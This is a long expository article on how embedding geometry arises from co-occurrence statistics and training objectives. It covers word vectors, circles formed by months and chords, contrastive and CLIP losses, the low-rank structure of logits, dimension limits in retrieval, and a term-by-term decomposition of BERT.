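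In the model, analogies survive the erasure of a relation's cells because the relation occupies so few of them. With eight attributes there are 256 words and 65,536 cells, and setting PMI to zero for every pair that differs only in gender changes 256 cells. This can shift an eigenvalue by at most about √256 = 16 times the size of a typical cell, whereas the eigenvalues of the attributes grow in proportion to the number of words, here 256. The gender of "king" is also reflected in how often the word occurs with all the others. On Wikipedia, erasing the cells for one family of analogies hardly lowered the accuracy on that family.

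The match gets worse in high dimensions. Erased cells and random noise both add meaningless directions, and once an embedding includes enough of them, analogies fail. The model also assumes that every combination of attributes exists as a word, but this matters less. When Korchinski and colleagues kept a random 15% of the words in a simulation with 12 attributes, analogies still worked very well. The model does not cover words with several meanings, such as "bank", or attributes that form a hierarchy.

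### Four seasons on a circle

Some words name positions, such as a time of year or a place on a map. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) assume that how often two such words co-occur, relative to chance, depends only on the distance between their positions. They call this translation symmetry, because shifting both positions by the same amount does not change this statistic.

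The four seasons make a small example. Suppose the table has the value 2 for a season with itself, 1 for adjacent seasons and 0 for opposite ones:

| | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winter | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| spring | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| summer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| autumn | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Multiplying the table by the vector (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (2, 0, −2, 0), so this vector is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2. The full list is:

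| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 2 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 |

Each coordinate of the embedding comes from an eigenvector scaled to length one and multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. The first eigenvector gives all four seasons the same coordinate, 1, which PCA removes when it subtracts the mean. The two eigenvectors with equal eigenvalues place winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). These points lie on a circle in calendar order. With the shared coordinate included, the inner products are 1 + 1 = 2 for a season with itself, 1 + 0 = 1 for neighbours and 1 − 1 = 0 for opposites, as in the table.

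A uniform shift of log k changes only the eigenvalue 4 and leaves the circle unchanged. The circle's two eigenvalues are equal, so PCA might return "winter against summer", "spring against autumn" or anything in between as an axis. An auditor can therefore interpret the plane, but should not give each axis a separate meaning.

The same calculation works for n equally spaced words on any cycle. If C(m) is the value for words m steps apart, the eigenvectors are Fourier modes, meaning cosine and sine waves that complete k full cycles around the circle, and their eigenvalues are

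λₖ = C(0) + C(1) cos(2πk/n) + … + C(n − 1) cos(2πk(n − 1)/n).

Word j then has two coordinates for each k, √(2λₖ/n) cos(2πkj/n) and √(2λₖ/n) sin(2πkj/n). The exceptions are the constant (k = 0) and, for even n, the alternating wave (k = n/2), which have only one coordinate each. If opposite seasons had the value 0.5 instead of 0, the alternating eigenvector (1, −1, 1, −1) would have eigenvalue 0.5. This would raise winter and summer slightly above the plane and lower spring and autumn, bending the circle into a saddle. The twelve months form a similar saddle, which researchers compare to a Pringle crisp.

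### Months, years and states

Karkada and colleagues measured co-occurrences in the English Wikipedia of November 2023, which had 2.72 billion words after cleaning, using a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The co-occurrence of two month names falls roughly exponentially with the time between the months. The theory then predicts a circle for each k with a radius proportional to 1/√(1 + (πσk)²), where σ sets how slowly co-occurrence falls. The radius shrinks as k grows, so slow waves are the strongest. A plot of the first two components therefore shows a plain circle, and the ripples appear only in later components.

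Historical years do not wrap around, so their waves need not complete a whole number of cycles. If x runs from −1 for the earliest year to 1 for the latest, the first component is proportional to sin(k₁x), where

k₁ = π − arctan(σk₁).

For σ = 1 this gives k₁ = 2.03, about two thirds of a cycle. The first component rises through most of the period and the second is U-shaped, so together they trace an open curve.

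This geometry also explains why a linear probe can recover a date. The probe adds up waves until they approximate a straight line, as in a Fourier series. For a long sequence that wraps around, Karkada and colleagues prove that a probe on the first r components can reduce the squared error to at most 12/(π²(r − 1)) of the variance in position, if slower waves have larger eigenvalues. This bound is about 12% for 11 components and 6% for 21. They tested the rate on the years 1900 to 2020, which do not wrap around, and the error on the training years fell as predicted. A linear probe can therefore recover dates from an embedding even if no single principal component increases evenly with the date.

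The team also compared the predictions with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They gave it sentences such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded the residual stream at the last token. Months formed a circle and years an open curve, as in the word vectors. For the 48 contiguous US states, they also tested EmbeddingGemma, a text embedding model. In both models, the leading components varied slowly across the map, much as they do in a table whose entries depend only on distance. The team showed the agreement for Gemma in plots of components and inner products, but gave no overall score. They also chose the two parameters of the states model by eye, although they report that the predicted patterns barely depend on them.

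There are several mismatches, most of which have a plausible source:

- "May" is also a verb, so its word vector lies off the circle. The team left it out when computing the principal components.
- The years of the two world wars make kinks in the curve, because so many articles discuss them.
- Gemma processes years digit by digit, which makes 1735, 1835 and 1935 look alike.
- Gemma's strongest component for states separates names of two tokens, such as New York, from the rest. The team omitted it from the comparison.
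- About half of the eigenvalues of the Wikipedia table are negative, whereas the main version of the theory assumes that none are. The theory therefore predicts the relative sizes of the components but usually not their absolute scale.

The word-vector results show that co-occurrence statistics are enough to produce these shapes, since the vectors contain nothing else. They do not show that Gemma obtains its circle by factorising a co-occurrence table, because Gemma learned to predict the next token and may reach the same shape from the same text in another way. Gemma also represents "May" differently depending on context, which a table with one row per word could not do. Given the bare word, Gemma keeps "May" off the circle in every layer, but in the sentence about months the distortion fades from layer to layer. Interventions are needed to determine whether Gemma uses the circle to work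 out which month comes next. An auditor who finds such a circle in a new model should regard it as the default result of training on ordinary text.

The circle also survives the removal of the counts that seem to define it. Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to exactly what chance predicts. Vectors with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months on a circle in the right order, and their inner products came close to the original, deleted values. The explanation resembles the one for analogies. "Ski" occurs more with December than with August, and many other words depend on the season too. If each word i has a favourite time of year tᵢ, and its frequency rises and falls around that time in the same way for all words, then averaging over the year gives

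P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)[1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)],

where K depends only on the time between tᵢ and tⱼ. This table has translation symmetry, and its leading eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words. Changing the 144 cells for pairs of months then makes little difference. But the circle survives only because the vectors have far fewer dimensions than the table. Vectors that fitted every cell exactly would instead reproduce the neutral values that the team had put in place of the originals.

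To test this explanation, the team built vectors from the months and only ten strongly seasonal words, again with the month pairs neutralised. This restored the circle of months, but using the number words "one" to "seventeen" instead did not. The team chose the seasonal words for their known relation to the months, so the test shows that such words contain the information, but not how typical they are. Randomly chosen words also helped, though more slowly.

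The result matters for audits of training data because deleting the sentences that state a relation directly may leave the relation in the embedding.

### Other symmetries: chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory beyond cycles and lines to any finite group of symmetries, and to continuous ones such as the rotations of a sphere. A symmetry here is a way of exchanging the words that leaves the table unchanged, such as replacing each season with the next.

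Applying a symmetry to an eigenvector gives another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. Shifting (1, 0, −1, 0) by one season gives (0, 1, 0, −1), which is why the seasons have an equal pair. The eigenvectors for each eigenvalue therefore form a space that the symmetries map to itself. Group theory lists the smallest possible spaces of this kind, the irreducible representations, and describes each by a matrix ρ(g) for every symmetry g. If exactly one symmetry g takes a fixed reference word to each of the n words, the coordinates of that word are

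√(λd/n) · ρ(g)ₐₛ,

where d is the number of rows of ρ(g), a and s pick out one of its entries, and λ is the eigenvalue. For a cycle, the entries of ρ are Fourier modes, and combining them into real numbers gives the cosines and sines above.

The symmetry determines which components are possible, and the text determines how strong each one is. Musical chords are an example. Transposition moves a chord up or down the scale, and inversion mirrors the scale and exchanges major and minor. Together they generate a group of 24 symmetries of the 24 major and minor triads. In the strongest components, the majors and the minors lie on two interleaved circles, and each semitone turns a chord by 30°, 60°, 90°, 120° or 150°. In Bach's chorales the 150° version dominates. A fifth is seven semitones, so it turns a chord by 1,050°, which is 30° short of three full turns. Neighbours on each circle are therefore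 a fifth apart, as in the circle of fifths from music theory.

Storan and colleagues first checked whether real counts have the symmetry. They replaced each group of cells that should be equal with the group's average, then measured how much of the table's variance remained. For months in text8, a Wikipedia sample of 17 million words, 87% remained. For 24,374 chords from 371 chorales, 82% remained, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close to that figure. The averaged chord table has 19 free numbers instead of 300.

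They then rotated the predicted and observed vectors into alignment and compared them. The table gives the average cosine between the two, where 1 is a perfect match, and the average after shuffling the labels.

| Items | Observed vectors | Cosine | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | text8 counts | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| Chords | Bach counts | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Chords | ChordBERT | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| Stars and constellations | counts from four star guides | 0.55 | 0.22 |
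| Stars and constellations | Mistral Large 2 | 0.92 | 0.12 |

The scores for months and Bach mostly confirm that the counts are symmetric, because the theorem guarantees the shape once the symmetry holds. Even for months the symmetry is only approximate, since the two leading eigenvalues are 2.17 and 1.59 and exact symmetry would make them equal. Raw counts also gave a cosine of only 0.90 until the team filtered out most uses of "may" as a verb. For chords, a test on held-out music provides stronger support. Predictions from 12 chorales matched the vectors from the other half of the collection with a cosine of 0.89, while the unsimplified table needed about 50 chorales to do as well.

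ChordBERT is a small transformer trained on chord sequences. Storan and colleagues estimated the strengths of the components from the network's own inner products, so its score does not test a prediction from counts. They also chose the layer where the expected pattern was strong. The result shows that this layer has the symmetry of the music, but not how the network acquired it.

The test on stars followed a 2026 report by Berdnikov and Liokumovich that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the theory predicts spherical harmonics, the counterpart of waves on a sphere. The first block of harmonics is the three coordinates of a point on the sphere, and the next two blocks contain five and then seven finer patterns. In Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, the leading components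 followed this order, except that the first block had a fourth component because one component largely separates stars from constellations. Five of the seven models showed the order clearly, Mixtral-8x22B was borderline, and GPT-OSS-120B showed little of it.

The evidence that this pattern comes from co-occurrence is weaker. Storan and colleagues searched 24 old astronomy books and kept the four, totalling 131,000 words, in which nearby objects occurred together significantly more often. This selection favours the result they were looking for, although they note that passing the filter does not guarantee the full pattern. text8 is 130 times as long and shows no relation between co-occurrence and position, partly because words such as "peacock" and "mimosa" usually do not refer to stars. In simulations, matching Mistral's score would take 32 to 64 times as much star-guide text. A large language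 model could well have been trained on that much, but it could also have learned the positions from tables of coordinates, and the experiments do not distinguish these explanations.

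## Theory for deep encoders: contrastive and next-token objectives

Skip-gram has a separate vector for every word, so training can move one word's vector without moving the others. In CLIP and language models, a network computes each vector from the input, and all inputs share the network's weights. The training objectives still resemble skip-gram's, because they reward high scores for things that occur together. Researchers can therefore work out which table the vectors would factorise if the network could place every input's vector freely. It is harder to tell how much of this result holds when the shared weights restrict where the vectors can go.

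### Contrastive learning as a factorisation

When images have no captions, contrastive learning makes matching pairs from the images themselves. A program randomly alters a photograph twice, for example by cropping, blurring or recolouring it, and the two altered versions, called views, form a pair. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021) prove in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* that one version of this training is a matrix factorisation.

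Let p(x | i) be the probability that photograph i produces the view x. The probability that a matching pair consists of x and x′ is then

w(x, x′) = average over all photographs i of p(x | i) · p(x′ | i).

These numbers define a graph whose nodes are views, with an edge between two views whenever some photograph can produce both. The graph covers every possible photograph, not just the training set. Write w(x) for the sum of w(x, x′) over all x′, which is the probability of drawing x at all. The normalised adjacency matrix has the entries

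Ā(x, x′) = w(x, x′) / √(w(x)w(x′)).

Suppose each view has a vector u(x) with d numbers, chosen to minimise the sum of (Ā(x, x′) − u(x) · u(x′))² over all pairs. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, the d leading eigenvectors of Ā give the best vectors. Now let f(x) be the output of the network and set u(x) = √w(x) · f(x). Expanding the square gives three sums:

Σ w(x, x′)²/(w(x)w(x′)) − 2 Σ w(x, x′) f(x) · f(x′) + Σ w(x)w(x′) (f(x) · f(x′))².

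The first sum does not depend on f, so it is a constant. The second is an average over matching pairs, because w(x, x′) is the probability of drawing such a pair. The third is an average over views drawn independently, whose probability is w(x)w(x′). The squared error therefore equals a constant plus

−2 · E₊[f(x) · f(x′)] + E₋[(f(x) · f(x′))²],

where E₊ is the average over matching pairs and E₋ the average over independent ones. This is the spectral contrastive loss. A program can estimate both averages from samples, so it never has to build the matrix, which would need a row for every possible view.

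For a single pair, the loss is lowest when f(x) · f(x′) equals R = w(x, x′)/(w(x)w(x′)), the ratio whose logarithm is PMI. In terms of R, the squared error is the sum of w(x)w(x′)(R − f(x) · f(x′))². The weights w(x)w(x′) have the same form as in correspondence analysis.

A small example shows the result. Suppose 45% of photographs show dogs, 45% show cats and 10% are too dark to tell. A dog photograph produces one of two dog views with equal probability, and a cat photograph one of two cat views. A dark photograph produces any of the four. Then R is 1.9 for two views of the same animal and 0.1 for views of different animals. The eigenvalues of Ā are 1, 0.9, 0 and 0, and two dimensions reproduce R exactly:

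| Views | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| both dog views | 1 | 0.95 |
| both cat views | 1 | −0.95 |

The first coordinate is a common offset and the second separates dogs from cats, although nobody gave the model any labels.

HaoChen and colleagues also prove that a linear probe can recover the classes. Their bound depends on two quantities. One is α, the error rate of the best possible guess at a photograph's class from one view. The other, ρₘ, measures how hard it is to cut the graph into m groups. For each group, take the share of its edge weight that leads outside, and note the largest share; ρₘ is the smallest value that any division into m groups achieves. In the example, dividing the views into dogs and cats gives 5%, while any division into three groups gives at least 52.5%, because it has to split an animal. If d is at least twice the number of classes, the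 probe's error is at most about

α / ρ²₍d/2₎,

up to a constant and logarithmic factors. So the probe does well if views rarely cross between classes and the vectors have enough dimensions for all the natural groups in the graph.

An auditor can use the theorem to claim that a probe can recover the classes, but not that each class has its own direction. The proof uses the fact that multiplying all vectors by an invertible matrix leaves the best probe's accuracy unchanged. If the classes share no views, their eigenvalues are all 1, and an SVD may return any mixture of the classes.

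The theorem also assumes that the network can represent at least one of the loss's global minima. HaoChen and colleagues accept that nobody could learn or even store a free vector for each view, so they rely on the network to produce vectors for views outside its training data.

### CLIP's similarities and PMI

CLIP compares images with captions and uses exponentials instead of squares. For an image x, training presents the true caption and n others drawn at random. The model has a score s(x, y) for each caption y and assigns it the probability

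exp s(x, y) / Σⱼ exp s(x, yⱼ).

The loss is minus the logarithm of the true caption's probability. It is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the correct ones, which follow from Bayes' rule. If caption yᵢ is the true one, it came from p(y | x) and all the others came from p(y). The chance that yᵢ is the true caption is therefore proportional to p(yᵢ | x)/p(yᵢ), and the best score is

s(x, y) = log[p(y | x)/p(y)] + c(x) = PMI(x, y) + c(x).

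The extra term may depend on the image, because it cancels in the fraction. CLIP also trains in the other direction, from captions to images, where the extra term may depend only on the caption. Both conditions hold only if the term is the same constant for all pairs. Skip-gram with negative sampling has the same optimum, with −log k as the constant. The spectral loss fits R itself rather than its logarithm. Since taking the logarithm affected analogies in word vectors, the choice of loss could also affect which features an auditor finds in an image model.

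Vectors with d dimensions often cannot reach this optimum. A table of their inner products has rank at most d, whereas the PMI table can have a much higher rank. For example, suppose n images each have their own caption, and PMI is a for every correct pair and b for every other pair. The PMI table is then (a − b)I plus b in every cell. Adding b to every cell makes at most one eigenvalue zero, so the rank is at least n − 1. A model with 512 dimensions can therefore match the PMI table exactly for at most 513 such images. CLIP's vectors also have length one, and the score is their inner product divided by a temperature τ, so it always lies between −1/τ and 1/τ.

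There is a good argument that none of this matters much, because a representation can be useful without capturing PMI. A search engine can find the right caption as long as its scores are in the correct order. Two dimensions are enough for any number of images if each image is at a different point on a circle and its caption is at the same point. Every image is then closest to its own caption, though the inner products are far from PMI.

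A model could also capture PMI perfectly and still be useless for classification. Suppose that no two of N photographs can produce the same view. The PMI of two views is then log N if they come from the same photograph and minus infinity if they do not. PMI therefore carries no information about classes, because views from two different dog photographs have the same PMI as views from a dog photograph and a lorry photograph. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* that the loss in this case only rewards separating individual photographs, not making classes easy to separate. If the trained vectors still group dogs together, the grouping must come from the network or the training algorithm.

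### Next-token prediction with free vectors

A language model ends in a similar product. Its last layer represents the text so far, h, as a vector φ(h), and the score of each possible next token z is w_z · φ(h). These scores are the logits, and exponentiating and normalising them gives the model's probabilities. If φ(h) were a free parameter for every text, with enough dimensions, the loss would be lowest at

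w_z · φ(h) = log p(z | h) + c(h) = PMI(z, h) + log p(z) + c(h).

PMI therefore appears here too, between a token and all the text before it, along with a term for how common the token is. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* finds that, under this assumption, the vectors approach the SVD factors of a centred table of which tokens follow which contexts as training proceeds.

The free-vector assumption is much less realistic for contexts than for words. A word may occur thousands of times in a corpus, but most passages of more than a few words occur only once. The free vector of such a passage could encode only the one token that came next. All passages followed by "the" would have the same target, whatever their topic, and a new passage would have no vector. Real models can handle new text because the network gives similar passages similar vectors, which the assumption leaves out.

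### Low rank across many prompts and continuations

A language model's next-token logits form a low-rank matrix because each logit is an inner product of two d-dimensional vectors. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, investigated whether this low rank extends to longer continuations. They built a table with a row for each opening passage h and a column for each combination of a continuation f and a next token z. Each entry is the log-probability of z after h followed by f, minus the average log-probability of all tokens at that point. If this table had rank r, r numbers per passage would determine the model's predictions after every continuation through inner products.

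The architecture does not guarantee this. Suppose the model's last layer had only one dimension. The logits after h and f would then be a fixed list of numbers multiplied by a number c(h, f). The network could compute c(h, f) from the two passages in any way, so the table of c(h, f) values could have full rank.

Golowich and colleagues measured five trained models: OLMo-1b, OLMo-7b, Llama-1b, Gemma-1b and Mamba-1.4b, which is not a transformer. They used up to 10,000 passages and 10,000 continuations, mostly short fragments of Wikipedia, and kept the 50 likeliest tokens for each continuation, so the largest tables had about 500,000 columns. The singular values fell roughly as a power law,

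σᵢ ≈ C · i^(−a).

The exponent a was 0.536 for OLMo-7b and slightly above ½ in most other cases, including tests on code, mathematics and scientific papers. It was 0.374 for OLMo-1b before training.

The value ½ matters because the squared size of the table is the sum of σᵢ². If a is greater than ½, this sum stays finite as the table grows, and a fixed number of directions can reach any chosen relative accuracy. If a is less than ½, the required number grows in proportion to the table. An exponent of 0.536 is only just on the favourable side. If all singular values after the first followed the fitted law exactly, the 500 strongest of them would leave these shares of the squared size unexplained:

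| Exponent | 10,000 rows | Unlimited rows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.536 (OLMo-7b) | 24% | 61% |
| 0.374 (untrained OLMo-1b) | 58% | 100% |

"Low rank" is therefore a relative description. Training clearly creates structure that the untrained network lacks, but a few hundred directions would be far too few to describe everything. Golowich and colleagues expect the power law to continue for larger tables. They also report that the fitted exponent tends to fall slightly as the table grows. Because the exponent is so close to ½, a slight fall could reverse the conclusion for very large tables.

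Other measurements suggest that the structure doesn't depend on which continuations were chosen. The team shuffled all the tokens among the continuations, turning them into nonsense, and computed the leading directions again. These overlapped with the original directions far more than random ones would. So if one passage's row is nearly a weighted sum of other rows, the same weights still approximate that row reasonably well for quite different continuations. The leading directions also overlapped between every pair of trained models. The closest passages tended to be about similar things, such as an airfield in Nigeria and an air base in Canada.

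This lets an auditor assign vectors to passages using only the model's outputs, but it does not identify the matching directions in the residual stream. The evidence is observational, and it is still an open question why the structure appears early in training.

### Equal loss, unequal usefulness

The theorem of HaoChen and colleagues requires a network that can reach the minimum of the loss. Saunshi and colleagues show that such a network may be worse than one that cannot. In their main example, each input is a list of 50 numbers, each +1 or −1. The sign of a weighted sum of the first ten determines the class. A view keeps these ten and multiplies the other 40 by a random factor between 0 and 1, much like fading the background of a photograph while preserving the animal in it.

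These views disturb only what is irrelevant, which seems ideal. But because fading never changes a sign, each view can come from only one input. The argument that the loss therefore does not distinguish good vectors from bad ones has three steps.

1. Giving all views of an input the same vector, namely their average, never increases the loss. This holds because the loss is a convex function of the inner products.
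2. Exchanging the vectors of two inputs leaves the loss unchanged. All inputs are equally likely, so the loss depends only on the collection of vectors and not on which input has which.
3. Some way of distributing the vectors among the inputs makes classification almost impossible. N inputs have nearly 2ᴺ divisions into two equal classes, but a linear classifier on d-dimensional vectors can produce only about Nᵈ of them. Most divisions are therefore far from anything the classifier can produce.

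So for any encoder, there is another with the same or lower loss whose vectors cause even the best linear classifier to err in almost half of all cases. With a million inputs and 512 dimensions, the formula in the proof gives an error of at least 44%. When inputs do not share views, therefore, no theorem can guarantee useful vectors from the views and the loss alone. The argument also covers vectors of fixed length, as long as the random alterations work the same way for every input.

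Saunshi and colleagues then trained encoders on 50,000 such inputs, using 20-dimensional vectors, and tested a linear classifier on 12,500 others. The table gives averages over ten runs for the trained encoders. The first two rows are for encoders that minimise the loss by construction. Weight decay, a common training option, keeps the weights small.

| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
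| Constructed, good | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed, bad | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear map | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear map has the highest loss but by far the best accuracy of the trained encoders. The two networks have almost the same loss but differ by 15 points in accuracy, so training settings matter as well as architecture.

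The linear map succeeds because it cannot give each input an arbitrary vector. To make the views of an input agree, it has to favour the coordinates that fading does not change. Among linear maps, the spectral loss ranks directions by the correlation between two views of the same input. This correlation is 1 on the first ten coordinates, where the views agree perfectly. On a faded coordinate, the average product between two views is ¼, because each factor averages ½, while the average square is ⅓, so the correlation is ¾. The best ten-dimensional linear map therefore keeps exactly the ten coordinates that determine the class. Saunshi and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends on the encoder being linear. If the class is simply one of these ten numbers, the error of any linear encoder is at most 320 times the amount by which its loss exceeds that of the best linear encoder.

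To test the argument on real images, the team used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and three architectures: a convolutional network (ResNet-18), a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer. With the usual alterations to the pictures, architectures with similar losses had similar accuracy. Without random cropping, their accuracy at similar losses began to differ. In the most extreme test, the team replaced 16 pixels of every view with a code that identified the original picture, so no two pictures shared a view. The transformer and the Mixer reached a much lower loss than ResNet but classified little better than chance, presumably because they used the code to match views. ResNet did not use the code and classified as well as before.

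Even with the usual alterations, an encoder can reach a low loss and still produce useless vectors. The team subtracted each class's average vector from the vectors in that class before computing the loss, and obtained an encoder with a low loss and poor accuracy. This procedure uses the class labels and would not occur by accident, so the result shows only that a low loss does not guarantee useful vectors in practice.

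Saunshi and colleagues trained a network to identify which of 5,000 pictures of the same class a new view came from, and it was right more than 99.5% of the time. They conclude that ordinary training may be close to the case without shared views, where the bound of HaoChen and colleagues guarantees almost nothing. HaoChen and colleagues can partly answer this objection, because their theory concerns the graph of all possible pictures, where near-duplicates link one dog to another. They had already accepted that two pictures in a training set almost never share a view, and a test with 5,000 pictures cannot rule out links in the larger graph. The experiment with the identifying code is harder to answer, because the code removes these links for nearly all pictures and ResNet still learned useful vectors.

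Text gave similar results. On AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics, each view was a copy of an article with 30% of its words removed. A model that averages word vectors classified about 90% of articles correctly. A transformer achieved a lower loss but failed at classification. When the views were the two halves of an article, both the transformer and a recurrent network failed. Adding the complete article as a third possible view fixed both models, even though it makes shared views less likely. Existing theory does not explain this improvement.

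An auditor therefore cannot derive what a deep encoder's vectors encode from its training objective and data alone, although this is approximately possible for skip-gram. Two deep encoders could have the same objective and data, and a probe could still find the classes in only one encoder's vectors.

### Is dimension a barrier to retrieval?

Free vectors are still useful for proving what no encoder could do. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) applies them to search. Suppose a collection has n documents, and every set of k documents should have a query that returns exactly that set. All vectors have length one, and each relevant document must score at least 2γ higher than each irrelevant one. The margin γ protects the ranking against small errors.

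The proof is a packing argument. Take two different sets S and T with queries u_S and u_T, a document v that is only in S and a document v′ that is only in T. Then

u_S · (v − v′) ≥ 2γ and u_T · (v′ − v) ≥ 2γ.

Adding these gives (u_S − u_T) · (v − v′) ≥ 4γ. Since v − v′ has length at most 2, the two queries are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the queries therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes in d dimensions shows that there are at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ queries. The number of sets is the binomial coefficient C(n, k), so

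d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ).

For a million documents and γ = 0.1, this requires 12 dimensions for k = 2, 52 for k = 10 and 425 for k = 100.

Weller and colleagues consider these bounds far too low in practice. For k = 2, they optimised free vectors by gradient descent, adding documents until the vectors could no longer return every pair. The largest number of documents for which they could return every pair grew roughly with the cube of the dimension. Extrapolating the curve gives about 500,000 documents for 512 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096.

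They also built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short descriptions of people and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?". Each question has two correct answers, and the questions cover nearly all pairs of 46 people. Leading text embedding models of 2025, with 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions, struggled to get even 20% of the correct answers into their first 100 results. BM25, a classical keyword-matching formula, scored almost perfectly, but it did worse than most embedding models when the team replaced the keywords with synonyms.

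Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, reply that dimension is much less of an obstacle than this suggests. If the margin may be tiny, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for any number of documents. For pairs, this is easy to check. Number the documents t = 1, 2, 3, … and let the score of document t for the pair a, b be

½ − (t − a)²(t − b)².

The score is ½ for a and b and at most −½ for all others. Expanding it gives a weighted sum of 1, t, t², t³ and t⁴, so it is the inner product of a query vector and a document vector, each with five numbers. Scaling the vectors to length one keeps the signs but makes the margin extremely small. The cubic curve therefore describes what gradient descent found with one particular loss, not a geometric limit. In experiments by Bangachev and colleagues, a loss that applies a sigmoid to each pair separately,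 as in skip-gram, succeeded in far fewer dimensions than the CLIP-style loss that Weller and colleagues used.

A practical system needs a reasonable margin, which the main theorem addresses. The best margin for all sets of k documents is about 1/(2√k), even with unlimited dimensions. Bangachev and colleagues prove that a number of dimensions proportional to k log n is enough to come close to it. They start from the best vectors in many dimensions and project the document vectors at random into fewer. For each set, the best margin equals the distance from the origin to the nearest weighted average of the document vectors, with the signs of the irrelevant ones flipped. The projection approximately preserves this distance. They also prove that the best margin requires at least on the order of k log(n/k) dimensions, so the result cannot be improved much.

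The limit on the margin also affects the figures from Weller and colleagues. Their figure of 425 assumes a margin of 0.1, but for k = 100 the best margin in any number of dimensions is about 0.05. With that margin, their formula gives 335.

In both papers, the required dimension grows with k, so a single vector is still poorly suited to queries with thousands of relevant documents. The size of the collection matters much less, since going from a million documents to a billion raises log n by only 50%. However, the theorem does not specify the constant in front of k log n, so it does not show that 1,000 dimensions are enough for any particular system.

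It also shows only that good vectors exist, not that an encoder can compute them from text. LIMIT has a small version with only the 46 people who appear as answers. Weller and colleagues could fit it with free vectors of 12 dimensions, but the best embedding model found fewer than 60% of the correct answers in its first two results. Training a model on similar questions hardly improved its results on the full test, but training on the test questions themselves helped. So the models fail this test for some reason other than a lack of dimensions.

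## Observation: decompositions of embeddings in use

The training objective does not determine what a deep encoder's vectors encode, so most audits of such models split the trained vectors into parts. These parts can come from the network's own arithmetic, averages over the data, a predefined list of words, or a dictionary that a second network learns.

### What each block of a transformer adds

Each layer of a transformer adds to a token's running vector in two steps. An attention block brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward block processes each token by itself. An auditor can therefore keep a list of everything the blocks added. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, did this for BERT, a text encoder that Google released in 2018. They write the final vector of token t as

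eₜ = iₜ + hₜ + fₜ + cₜ.

Here i comes from the token's starting vector and its position, h from all the attention blocks, f from all the feed-forward blocks, and c from constants that the network adds.

The complication is layer normalisation, which BERT applies after every block. It turns a vector v into

g ⊙ (v − m)/s + b,

where m is the mean of v's coordinates, s is their standard deviation, g and b are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Dividing by s is not a linear operation, because s depends on v. For any particular token, however, s is just a number that one can record while the network runs. The normalisation then multiplies every earlier term by the same g/s, and b and m go into c. The input term passes through all the normalisations, the output of the last feed-forward block through only one. Calculated in this way, the four terms add up to BERT's actual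 vectors to within 0.0000001.

Suppose the input contributes (2, −2, 0, 0) and an attention block adds (0, 0, 2, −2). The sum has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, so normalising it (with g = 1 and b = 0) gives (1, −1, 0, 0) from the input plus (0, 0, 1, −1) from attention. If the attention output were three times as large, the standard deviation would be 4.47 and the input's part would shrink to (0.45, −0.45, 0, 0), although the input had not changed. The terms still add up exactly to the normalised vector, but each depends on the others through the standard deviation.

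To measure how much a term t contributes to the whole vector e, Mickus and colleagues use the share

e · t / ‖e‖².

The four shares always add up to 100%. In the example, the input's share falls from 50% to 10%. A share is not a percentage of information, and it can be negative or exceed 100% when terms cancel. If (1, 0) is the sum of (3, 0) and (−2, 0), the shares are 300% and −200%.

On 10,000 sentences from the European Parliament, the input term dominated BERT's early layers but made up only 4.5% of the final vector. Attention averaged no more than 30% in any layer, while the feed-forward blocks accounted for 40% or more in most layers. The feed-forward share may be larger partly because it passes through fewer normalisations. The constants made up as much as 23% of the final vector. They shift all of BERT's vectors towards the same region, which may be one reason unrelated tokens often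 have similar vectors.

The team gave single terms to a classifier and found that a term with a large share is not necessarily useful. One task was to predict words that the team had hidden or altered, which is also BERT's training task. The other was to choose the right sense of an ambiguous word, where always guessing the most frequent sense is 57% accurate.

| Terms | Hidden words, BERT's own output layer | Hidden words, newly trained linear layer | Word senses |
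|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 3.1% | 15.1% | 58.1% |
| Attention | 39.6% | 49.3% | 66.7% |
| Feed-forward | 1.4% | 53.8% | 64.6% |
| Constants | 4.4% | 9.7% | 57.3% |
| All four | 57.3% | 55.7% | 66.0% |

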